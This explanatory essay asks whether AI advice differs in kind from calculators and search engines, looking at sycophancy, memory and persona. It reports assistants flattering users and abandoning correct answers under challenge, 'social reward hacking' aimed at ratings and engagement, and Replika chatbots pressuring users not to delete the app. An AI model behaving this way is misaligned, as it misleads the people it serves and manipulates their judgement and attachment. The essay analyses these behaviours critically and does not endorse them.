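# Does AI advice differ in kind from calculators and search engines? Flattery, memory and persona

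## The claim and the three tools it compares

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use these assistants for facts, code and sums, and also for personal advice and support, which had become one of the most common uses by 2025, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

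Some people think an AI assistant that gives advice can make its users dependent in ways that a calculator or search engine never could, because it flatters them, remembers what they told it and adapts its persona. Others think it is one more tool, and that people once raised the same alarm about calculators and search engines.

The claim combines three properties, flattery, memory and persona, that can occur separately. An assistant could flatter a stranger. It could remember a user's long history and still disagree with her every day, or sound like an old friend while telling her that she behaved badly. A study that varies one property and holds the others fixed can therefore show which of them produced an effect.

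Researchers call the flattery sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts or the merits warrant. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, apply the word to facts, judgements and feelings. An assistant can go along with a user who has a date wrong, thinks too well of her own conduct, or is angrier than the event deserves. Human flatterers want something in return, but an assistant has no such aim, and Du and colleagues trace its flattery to training data, optimisation and design choices. They also point out that it happens in private, with no bystander to show disapproval.

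Agreement alone does not prove flattery. If a user missed a wedding because she was in hospital, "you did nothing wrong" is the right answer. Flattery can also involve disagreeing with the user. Cheng and colleagues describe a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong. A reply that she did nothing wrong contradicts her stated belief but still tells her what she hoped to hear. They call this social sycophancy because the reply affirms the person and not a claim. They measure it by the endorsement rate, which is the share of answers that approve of the user's action among answers that give a clear verdict on it.

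Memory is information about a user that a system keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. Personalisation is broader and covers any change in output based on what the system knows about the user. A persona is the tone and character a system presents, such as warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. A system with a relationship-seeking persona shows personality, simulates emotion, discloses things about itself and signals investment in the user.

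### One sum and one question

Suppose someone wants to know what 347 × 28 comes to, and also wants to ask: "Was I wrong to skip my brother's wedding?"

A calculator's result depends only on the keys pressed. Everyone who enters the same calculation gets 9,716, whatever answer they hoped for, and no one can enter the question about the wedding.

A search engine usually handles the sum with a built-in calculator. For the wedding it returns a list of pages, perhaps advice columns and forum threads about other people's families. The order depends on the words of the query, on the engine's ranking and to some extent on data about the user, such as location or past searches. Someone who searches for "reasons to skip a sibling's wedding" will probably find more comfort than someone who searches for "brother hurt I missed his wedding", so a search engine can also lead people to what they want to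 read. But other people wrote those pages, for other readers, and the list often sets opposing opinions side by side. (Many search engines now print an AI-written answer above the list. For the present comparison that answer belongs with the assistants.)

A conversational assistant will normally give 9,716 as well, but its input also includes the rest of the conversation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) responded to assistants' answers, including answers to mathematics problems, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants of that time sometimes apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. A user has no way to enter such an objection into a calculator, though newer assistants may well keep a correct answer to a simple multiplication when challenged.

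In the wedding example, the assistant writes a verdict for this one user, based only on her account. The verdict may change if she mentions that the brother once insulted her, if she spent the previous ten messages complaining about him, or if the assistant has a stored profile of her. The assistant's training also made some kinds of answer more likely than others. She has no answer key to check the verdict against.

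| Tool | The sum | The wedding question | What the output depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 9,716 | No output | The keys pressed |
| Search engine | 9,716, from a built-in calculator | A ranked list of pages by other people | The query, the ranking, some user data |
| Conversational assistant | 9,716, normally | A verdict written for this user | The wording, the conversation, any stored profile, the training objective |

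### How preference training can produce flattery

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate more highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose the wedding question is one of the training prompts, and the model writes one answer that suggests an apology to the brother and another that assures the user she was right to put herself first. A rater picks the answer they prefer. The developers use many thousands of such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting how raters would judge them. They then adjust the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. If the raters tended to prefer comforting answers, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher, and the assistant will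 learn to give them more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Write $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for the chance that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before the training, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. In the idealised case the trained model gives the answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

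where $\beta$ stands for how hard the training pushes and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer gains or loses weight according to its score. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let half of the model's answers on the wedding side with the user, and let each of those score one point more than each of the rest. With $\beta = 1$ the odds of a siding answer rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, and its share climbs from 50% to 73%. With $\beta = 2$ it reaches 88%. If only 1% of the answers had sided with her to begin with, $\beta = 1$ would lift them to less than 3%.

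That last figure explains why the sum and the wedding question turn out differently. A model that is nearly certain of 9,716 produces hardly any wrong but agreeable answers for training to reinforce. It produces many more agreeable answers when a question could go either way, so training can reinforce them even if the scores favour them only slightly.

A reward model's lean towards agreement has to come from the ratings. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, and that a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement. To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake, they took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken view. For each question they produced 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly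 available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the top-scoring one, agreement with the mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority.

To measure how much raters prefer agreement, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset, had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, and checked which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Some of the flattery was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot be its only source.

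In a study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three collections of human choices to measure whether people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. They subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers chose, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which had annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. For mistaken claims about moral and interpersonal matters, such as a bad excuse for missing a wedding, the difference was 23.4 points towards agreement in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. An assistant's tendency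 to agree on such questions may thus depend a good deal on whose votes its developer used, but this is an inference, because the researchers did not train models on these collections.

Developers also collect ratings from language models, by having one model grade another's answers against a written rubric. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write a rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric gave higher scores to answers that validate the user's views and lower scores to those that challenge them, although the request never mentioned flattery. They then trained a small model on 20 pairs of rubrics, with one rubric in each pair stressing a value and the other stressing its opposite. The rubrics that stressed the value led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. This gap is modest, and the team had picked the 20 values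 because they looked likely to produce it. With 20 values drawn at random, the effect went in both directions.

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to come back for them, so developers also have little commercial reason to remove the flattery. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and attributed the flattery partly to giving short-term user feedback too much weight.

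### How memory and persona reach the answer

ChatGPT's memory shows how much information about a user a product can now draw on when answering a question. OpenAI released the first version in April 2024. It relied largely on users telling it what to remember, and the information it saved became outdated, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI then added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that combines information from many conversations without being asked. In June 2026, the company began rolling out a rebuilt version that also writes a summary of the user, which the user can read and correct.

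According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It searches the whole history only when context looks likely to help. Many assistants place a user profile or earlier conversations before the current query, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe. The model processes all of this as input text, so the stored profile becomes part of the question even though the user did not type it in the current query.

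If she complained about her brother in March, the answer about the wedding in October can take his faults as given. That may be useful, since a friend who knew the family would do the same, but the assistant may also be relying on a one-sided story she has forgotten telling. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy that such context can produce. An answer shows agreement sycophancy when it is too approving, and perspective sycophancy when it frames the matter through the user's own outlook, for instance by treating family duties as optional because she does. The second kind can occur without any approval. Memory can also affect how an older tool, the search engine, is used. ChatGPT may draw on what it has stored to word a web search, so two people who ask the same thing can set off different queries.

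Users can turn memory off, delete items, or open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" before it starts. The product may list the sources that shaped an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting the chat or file it came from.

The persona comes partly from training. A developer that rewards warmth gets a warmer model, and the supportiveness rubric shows how easily agreement can come with warmth. Instructions also shape the persona. ChatGPT's custom instructions let a user tell the system what it should know and how it should respond, so she can ask for a blunt critic or a gentle listener. A preset persona can work the same way, except that the developer has written the instruction. Tone can also drift during a conversation as the model picks up the user's style. None of these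 influences determines what the model advises. A gentle listener can still tell the user that she owes her brother an apology, so an experiment on warmth has to keep the content of the advice constant.

### Four kinds of dependence

"Dependence" covers several different things, and evidence for one of them says little about the rest.

The oldest worry is that people will lose skills through cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as arithmetic or remembering, to an outside aid. Offloading does no harm by itself. The loss shows only when someone has to do the task unaided and does it worse than before, so researchers can test for it by taking the tool away.

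Overreliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong, or when one's own judgement would be better. Someone who multiplies 347 by 28 on a calculator, mistypes 347 as 3,470 and copies down 97,160 without checking has overrelied on it, even if they are good at arithmetic. Researchers can measure overreliance by planting errors in a tool's output and counting how many of those errors people accept.

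Emotional dependence means needing contact with a system for comfort or validation and being distressed without it. Du and colleagues list it separately from overreliance among the risks of sycophancy. Researchers can ask about it in questionnaires, but heavy use alone does not establish it, since a person may use an assistant all day for spreadsheets.

The remaining kind of dependence is preferring the system to people as a source of advice. Someone may take the wedding question to an assistant before her sister, feel no distress when the service is down, and still hear fewer objections than she used to. The word "dependence" in the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper is closest to this meaning. They measured trust and the wish to use the system again, neither of which amounts to distress at going without it.

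### Three tests of a difference in kind

A difference in kind is a difference in what causes dependence or in what the dependence consists of, not just in how much of it there is. None of the works named so far makes this distinction, but three tests can be used to make it.

On one reading, the claim that AI advice differs in kind requires a cause of dependence that the older tools lack. The candidates are flattery, memory and persona. A study must show not only that assistants have such a property but that it produced the dependence, and that the same advice from a neutral page, or from an assistant with the property switched off, would have produced less. If people follow an assistant merely because it is quick and writes well, the cause is convenience, which calculators and search engines also offered.

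Another test is whether AI advice causes a harm that the older tools do not. Weaker mental arithmetic would fail this test, however large the loss, because calculators can cause it too. Distress at losing access to a particular system might pass. So might growing more certain of being right in a quarrel, if an evening of reading sympathetic forum threads does not have the same effect.

The practical test is whether precautions that work for calculators and search engines fail for assistants. Someone who doubts a calculator can repeat the sum, and someone who doubts a web page can open another. But asking an assistant whether it is sure may change its answer for no good reason, because the doubt becomes part of the input. A second assistant may also be sycophantic, since Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from three developers. Turning memory off removes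 the user's profile but doesn't change the assistant's training. Even so, the test requires evidence that careful users still go wrong, and new tools may allow new precautions. For example, Jain and colleagues cite work in which models agreed more with a belief stated in the first person than with the same belief stated in the third, so the user might get a more candid answer about the wedding if she asked as though a stranger had skipped it.

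## The arguments for and against a difference in kind

### Advice that follows the person who asks

Someone who asks for advice often has a view already and wants to know whether it is any good. The case for a difference in kind can begin there:

1. People ask for advice partly to find out whether their own view is mistaken.
2. An answer can tell them this only if a mistaken view would have drawn a different answer from a sound one.
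3. An assistant whose developer rewards it for approval tends to fit its answer to the view the user already holds.
4. The user usually cannot tell from the answer alone whether this has happened.
5. Such an assistant can therefore fail at the purpose of advice while seeming to serve it.

A bathroom scale that showed whatever weight its owner hoped to see would be right whenever her hope matched her real weight, and she might well prefer it to her old one. But she would learn nothing from it even then, because it would have shown the same figure whatever she weighed. An assistant that only leans towards agreement is more useful than that, but how much its agreement should count depends on how often it would have agreed with someone who was wrong.

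A calculator's errors are unrelated to the total its user hopes for. A flattering answer from an assistant errs toward what the user already thinks, which makes it the error she is least likely to notice. Her views can also affect what she finds with a search engine, through how she words the query and which result she opens. The argument therefore separates assistants sharply from calculators but much less sharply from search engines.

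It also doesn't cover every request for advice. Some people want comfort, permission, or help with something they have already decided. A woman who has decided to apologise to her brother for missing his wedding, and wants help with the wording, does not need anyone to question her decision. But "Was I wrong?" can be a request for comfort or for a verdict, and someone who wanted comfort may remember the answer as a verdict the next day.

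Assistants also differ in how much they adapt. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement with a mistake on only a minority of prompts, and a developer could choose to reward correction. Because the fault lies in a training objective, the next version of an assistant may not have it. Users can also test for it. The woman could open a new chat and tell the story as her brother would. If the assistant takes his side as readily as it took hers, its support was little evidence that she was right.

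### How memory and persona turn use into a relationship

A separate argument is based on memory and persona, which the flattering scale lacks. It would apply even to an assistant whose individual answers were fairly balanced.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, ask why people might treat a chatbot differently from a washing machine, a search engine or a smartphone. Heavy use cannot be the reason, because people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, yet a phone connects them to other people and is not itself a party to the relationship. Detailed information about the user is not enough either, because recommendation systems hold a lot of data on people's habits and most people feel no closeness to them.

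Kirk and colleagues draw on older research about how people respond to computers to name two conditions. The technology must give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and the user must perceive it as a source of communication and not merely a channel for someone else's. A calculator meets neither condition. A search engine mostly passes on what other people have written. A conversational assistant gives social cues all the time, and a stable persona makes it easy to perceive as the speaker.

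This makes an exchange feel social, but a social exchange need not be part of a relationship, as a chat with a stranger on a train shows. Kirk and colleagues take three features of relationships from the psychology of human couples and friends: interdependence (each party's behaviour affects the other), irreplaceability (neither could be swapped for someone else without changing the relationship's character) and continuity (past exchanges shape later ones). Only the user's perception of these features matters, so the system need not feel anything.

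Memory affects all three. An assistant that recalls earlier conversations provides continuity. If its answers change as it learns about the user, and she changes how she talks to it, she may come to see the two of them as influencing each other. A rival product without that history is a poor substitute, however good its answers are. If the assistant also carries out tasks, such as booking and paying, she relies on it for practical help too. When the paper appeared in February 2025, most conversations with an assistant still began with no memory of earlier ones, and Kirk and colleagues presented lasting personalisation as a coming trend. Two months later, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats.

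People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and closeness can impair their judgement of that advice. Kirk and colleagues connect this with reward hacking, in which an AI system maximises its reward by a route its designers did not intend, as a cleaning robot would if it knocked over vases so that it could clean up more mess. In what they call social reward hacking, a system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in order to gain short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Their examples include flattery and emotional pressure not to leave. Chatbots from Replika, a companion app, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

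The user's preferences can also change. In the argument from the purpose of advice, the woman wants the truth about her conduct throughout, and the assistant fails to tell her. But after months of sympathetic conversation, she might sincerely prefer an adviser who takes her side, and rate its answers accordingly. Developers who relied on her ratings would be using a standard that their own product had helped to set. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" for the task of fitting a system to a person's goals while allowing for this mutual influence. They frame it around the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging with others). An assistant that drafts every difficult message may satisfy her wish for help today but leave her less able to write one herself. One that steers her preferences may leave her making choices that are not fully her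 own. A companion that never disagrees may make it harder for her to put up with relatives who have ordinary grievances.

These effects are possible, but the paper contains no new experiment on them. Kirk and colleagues also allow for the opposite outcome, in which companionship eases loneliness and a well-designed system is deliberately built to be a little harder to rely on. They note that most research on people and computers has used single sessions, which cannot show how a relationship develops.

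Some of the evidence cited for a difference in kind shows that people responded socially to machines long before language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people preferred computers that flattered them and matched their personality. Today's assistants add fluent conversation, stored history and daily use by people who came for something else, such as help with a spreadsheet.

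Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, distinguished four relations that people can have with a technology. In an embodiment relation, a tool such as a bat or a keyboard can become almost an extension of the body. In a hermeneutic relation, a person interprets what the technology shows, such as the reading on a thermometer. In a background relation, the technology runs unnoticed, as air conditioning does. In an alterity relation, the person's attention rests on the technology itself, and she deals with it as a "quasi-other", rather as she would deal with another being. People read a calculator's display as they read a thermometer, and for the most part they use a page of search results the same way.

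Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, argue that ChatGPT's interface draws users towards an alterity relation. In applications built on the earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3, the user typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it, which felt like operating a tool. In 2022, ChatGPT put a similar model behind a chat window, on the phones and laptops people already used to message friends, and their messaging habits carried over. Users could still give a model text to continue, but conversation had become easier. The relations can still overlap, since someone who asks ChatGPT about the weather gets both a reading and a conversational partner.

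If Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann are right, much of the difference between an assistant and a search engine comes from the chat window, not the language model behind it, and a designer could remove that difference. Ihde's vocabulary does not settle whether the difference is one of kind, however, because his own examples of quasi-others include a spinning top, a sports car and an ordinary computer. Being a quasi-other can therefore hardly be what makes an assistant unusually risky, and for that reason some later philosophers have proposed a further category for chatbots and social robots. The distinction describes how people experience a technology, and evidence is needed to show whether that experience makes them dependent.

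### Calculators for words

The best-known comparison on the other side comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. After several American school districts banned ChatGPT, he responded that "we adapted to calculators", according to Gizmodo's *The CEO Behind ChatGPT Says Schools Need to Get Over Their Cheating Fears*. In June 2023 he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that education had a new tool, "sort of like a calculator for words", according to NDTV's *Homework Will "Never Be The Same" Says ChatGPT Founder* (2023).

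Altman was talking about homework. He argued that schools had changed what they asked of pupils once calculators were cheap, and could do so again. An LSE blog post (2023) objected that nobody yet had data on ChatGPT's long-term effects on students, which was true, since the product was only a few months old. But neither Altman nor the post was discussing people who confide in a chatbot about their families.

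In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users who had grown fond of the old model protested until the company promised to bring it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman's comment that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. This was an impression, formed while the most upset users were also the loudest. Still, it makes his calculator comparison poor evidence against worries about attachment.

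Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, used the same phrase more precisely. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, Willison (2023) warned readers against using a model as a search engine, because it may invent facts. He advised them to supply the facts and ask the model only to work on them, for example by summarising a report or rewriting a paragraph in plainer language. On this view, the calculator comparison is advice about how to use a model well.

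Willison added a flaw pointed out by a reader, that a calculator, unlike a language model, gives the same result every time. He later quoted a critic, Anthony Bucci, who objected that a calculator has a definite set of uses and well-understood behaviour, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended. The wedding question illustrates Bucci's objection. The user can paste in her account of the quarrel, but "Was I wrong?" is not a request for an operation with a known correct result, whereas "summarise this" more or less is.

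Two years later, in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) described how memory had got in the way of using ChatGPT as he recommended. He gave it a photograph of a dog and asked it to put the dog in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives, which he had mentioned in other chats. He had also been testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, and had to start again when he realised that his chat history had given the location away. When he got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, it included his interests, his habit of cross-checking information, and a count of messages rated as good or bad "interaction quality".

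Willison complained that he no longer controlled the input. Someone who treats a model as a calculator needs to know what has gone into it, and with memory on she doesn't fully know. He was not describing emotional dependence, and he saw uses for memory if he could confine it to one project, an option OpenAI added in August 2025. His case still bears on the practical test of a difference in kind, because watching what he typed stopped working as a precaution when the product began adding text automatically. Confining memory to a project then restored part of his control.

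### Catalogues, markets and the Web

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) defend a broader version of the tool view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue against thinking of large models as intelligent agents. A model lets people draw on information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search do. It also reorganises that information, in a way they compare to markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know in a single number, leaving out most of the detail. A language model similarly produces an incomplete but usable summary of a vast body of text.

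On this account, the agent on the screen is a kind of fiction. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, because people have always passed on information through characters they knew were not real. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. By the same reasoning, the woman who asks about the wedding is consulting many people who have written about weddings, brothers and guilt. Shalizi (2025), the statistician among the four, wrote that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

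He and Henry Farrell returned to the subject the following year in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They grant that users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine when they are dealing with an assembly of people, but they regard such illusions as common in modern life. They note that people also speak of "the market" or "the state" as if it had intentions, and they believe that neither markets nor language models have any.

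Much of this is compatible with the argument from the purpose of advice. That argument requires only that the answer vary with the view of the person asking, not that the system have a mind or intentions. A library catalogue also summarises human knowledge, but it does not change its entries to suit the reader's feelings. Farrell and colleagues mention that human judgement enters the system when people rate answers, but they do not discuss what happens when raters prefer answers that agree with them. They identify another weakness of models, which do best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare ones. Someone with an unusual family might then get poor advice even from an assistant with no tendency to flatter.

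Farrell and colleagues think that the earlier technologies provoked "justified concerns" about misinformation, uniformity and power, so their comparison also gives little support to the view that people are repeating old worries that came to nothing. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets with deposit insurance and securities regulation. People had to fight for these remedies. Because the remedies differed between technologies, calling a model a social technology doesn't settle which ones it needs.

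Calling AI "normal" doesn't rule out a difference in kind either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and deny that the label understates AI's impact. Electricity brought a danger of electrocution that steam engines had not posed, and it led to wiring rules. An assistant could be normal in this sense and still cause a kind of dependence that calculators do not.

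### When deference is part of the job

Mike Caulfield, who builds tools for finding information, goes further and defends some of what critics call sycophancy. In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, he imagines a spreadsheet with AI inside it. A user who knows that a contract is about to arrive enters her expected income for next year. The spreadsheet tells her that the figure is too high, refuses to fill the cell, and refers her to an encyclopaedia article about human biases. Nobody would want such a spreadsheet, yet it does what people ask of chatbots when they demand more resistance to users' mistaken beliefs.

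His real examples come from Arc, his tool for reconstructing scenes in films. He described a moment in *Romancing the Stone* in which a woman finds the villain under a table and beats him up. The system replied that he had probably misremembered the scene, which was playing on his television. At other times he was wrong and wanted to be corrected, such as when he got a film's title slightly wrong. A rule that a model must always correct a mistaken user could not work, because the model is often mistaken instead.

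Caulfield concludes that a chatbot's reply to a request for information is a "fancy search result" that looks like an opinion. On this view, an agreeable reply may only mean that the system worked from the premises of the query, as any search must to some extent. He wants designers to reduce the impression that anyone is offering an opinion, and teachers to explain what the output is. His comparison is hard to reconcile with Willison's 2023 warning against using models as search engines, although Willison noted even then that some products ran a real search first and worked from the results. Both want users to stop treating the system as a person who knows things, but they disagree about which tool users should compare it to.

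Caulfield's case is convincing when the user has better evidence than the system, as he did with the film in front of him. The woman in the wedding question likewise knows whether she was in hospital and what her brother said to her, and an assistant that disputed these facts would be useless. But "I was right to stay away" is a conclusion, and an assistant can accept every fact she reports without accepting that. Unlike someone searching for a film scene, she has asked for a judgement, so a reply that assumes her conclusion is right doesn't give her what she asked for.

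He allows for part of this when he says that people with mistaken ideas about their health or money often welcome correction. His remedy, redesigning the interface, also presupposes that the conversational form has an effect. There would be little reason for it if it made no difference whether people received the same material as an opinion or as a set of search results. On that point he is close to Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, who approach it from philosophy.

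### Flattering friends, paid advisers and social media feeds

One objection to all these comparisons with tools is that they use the wrong baseline. People take questions about a wedding, for example, to a friend who always sides with them, or to a counsellor or coach who wants them to book another session, not to a calculator. Much of what they read about other people's families comes from social media feeds that companies have tuned to hold their attention. Friends have always flattered, remembered and adjusted their tone.

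Comparing an assistant to a friend concedes that it is not just another calculator, so this objection fails against the claim about tools. It is a stronger objection to the further claim that the risk is new in human life. Du and colleagues offer support for both sides of that question. They argue that flattery by a machine appeals to the same wish to think well of oneself as flattery by a person, and they cite studies in which computer-generated praise pleased people who knew it was insincere. Human flatterers also have some advantages. They can steer the conversation towards an opening for praise, while an assistant mostly waits until the user has revealed her opinion. They can also smile, nod and lower their voices, while an assistant usually has only text.

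Other differences make an assistant's flattery harder to discount. A human flatterer normally has a known role, such as salesman or subordinate, that the listener can allow for. Du and colleagues observe that an assistant's role is undefined and may shift from expert to confidant within one conversation. A human flatterer's character also limits what she will say and to whom, whereas an assistant's flattery comes from statistical tendencies that operate across all topics and users. A friend who dropped her opinion at the first objection, as assistants sometimes do, would lose some credibility.

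Friends flatter in different ways, so someone who asks three of them may get three different answers and learn something from the disagreement. If the brother puts his side of the story to the same assistant, the breadth of those tendencies may lead it to reassure him as warmly as it reassured his sister, and each will come away with what looks like an independent judgement in their favour. A friend of both could hardly keep this up, because brother and sister would eventually compare notes and she would have to face them.

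Paid advisers, like AI assistants, may lose clients who feel criticised. In many professions, though, an adviser can lose a licence or face a lawsuit over bad advice, and the client knows who is paying the adviser. Social media feeds are closer to assistants in another respect, because they remember users and adapt to them to raise a metric. Kirk and colleagues count it as reward hacking when a system nudges people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. But a feed selects other people's posts and does not answer questions about a user's own conduct, and few users feel that they know it.

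| Adviser or tool | Fits its output to the user's view | Remembers the user | Users deal with it as someone | What restrains the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | Nothing to restrain |
| Search engine | Partly, through the query | To some extent | Rarely | Opposing pages in the same list |
| Social media feed | Yes, by selecting posts | Yes | Rarely | Other users' replies |
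| Flattering friend | Often | Yes | Yes | Her reputation, mutual acquaintances |
| Paid adviser | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Professional duties, liability |
| Conversational assistant | Tends to, depending on training | If memory is on | Often | Its training, the user's settings |

Each entry in the assistant's row has a precedent, but their combination, with such weak outside restraints, is unusual. Whether this is harmful depends partly on what the assistant replaces. It may displace better advice from a candid sister, but even a somewhat flattering assistant could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have asked nobody, or only a forum full of people with the same grievance.

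### Where two American laws draw the line

Legislators who want to regulate some of these systems and not others have to answer the question. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user. As enacted, it applies only to systems that do all three of the following: keep information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, ask emotional questions the user did not prompt, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts customer service systems and those that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

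California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a broader test. It defines a companion chatbot as a system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The exemptions include bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some video-game characters, and certain voice-controlled speakers.

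A companion app such as Replika, which has memory and displays affection, meets both definitions, while a calculator or a search engine that returns a list of pages meets neither. General assistants are harder to classify. New York's definition depends largely on what the company designed the product to do, and a developer could point out that its assistant seldom asks unprompted questions about feelings, or that it sells the product mainly as a help with work. California's definition depends on what the system can do. A warm assistant with its memory switched on seems capable of meeting social needs, whatever its developer intended, and the exemption for productivity bots might not cover it once people also confide in it.

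Both definitions are based on memory and persona, so they follow Kirk and colleagues' argument about relationships. Neither mentions flattery. An assistant that approved of whatever its users had done would probably fall outside both laws if it kept no memory and used a neutral tone. Either law could apply to a gruff companion that remembered its users, even if it contradicted them daily.

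## What agreement does to belief: simple models

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Besides the starting belief it needs two numbers: how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how probable if it were false. Statisticians call these likelihoods, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* regrets, because a likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence and not how likely the hypothesis is. The rule is easiest to use with odds, where 60% sure means odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods to get the new odds:

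$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay where it was.

### A frank friend and a flattering assistant

Suppose the woman who missed her brother's wedding is 60% sure that she was right to stay away. She asks a frank friend, who agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. If he agrees, her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 80/30 = 4, or a probability of 80%. If he disagrees, her confidence should fall to 30%.

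Now suppose she asks an assistant that agrees with her 90% of the time, whether or not she is right. Its agreement carries no information, so she should stay at 60%. But if she assumes it is as frank as her friend, she will go to 80%. If she asks three times, gets agreement each time and counts the replies as independent, her odds become 1.5 × (8/3)³, or about 28 to 1, and she is about 97% sure. Even if she were wrong, the assistant would agree all three times in about 73% of cases, while three separate friends as frank as the first would all agree less than 3% of the time.

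The multiplication is correct for independent evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that a Bayesian reaches the same result by taking such evidence piece by piece or all at once. Three replies from one assistant are not independent, just as three from one friend would mostly repeat each other. Philosophers dispute how much such opinions can add. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warned novices against settling disputes between experts by counting how many take each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle about non-independent opinions that Goldman relied on.

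Few assistants would be as uninformative as this one. Suppose another agrees automatically half the time and otherwise judges as the frank friend does.

| Adviser | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Her belief after agreement | Her belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank friend | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Assistant that ignores the merits | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
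| Half automatic, half frank | 90% | 65% | 67.5% | 30% |

Agreement from the assistant that agrees automatically half the time is much weaker evidence than agreement from the friend, but its disagreement is equally strong evidence, because it never disagrees automatically. A user who knew this could give more weight to the assistant's objections than to its support.

### When an answer carries information

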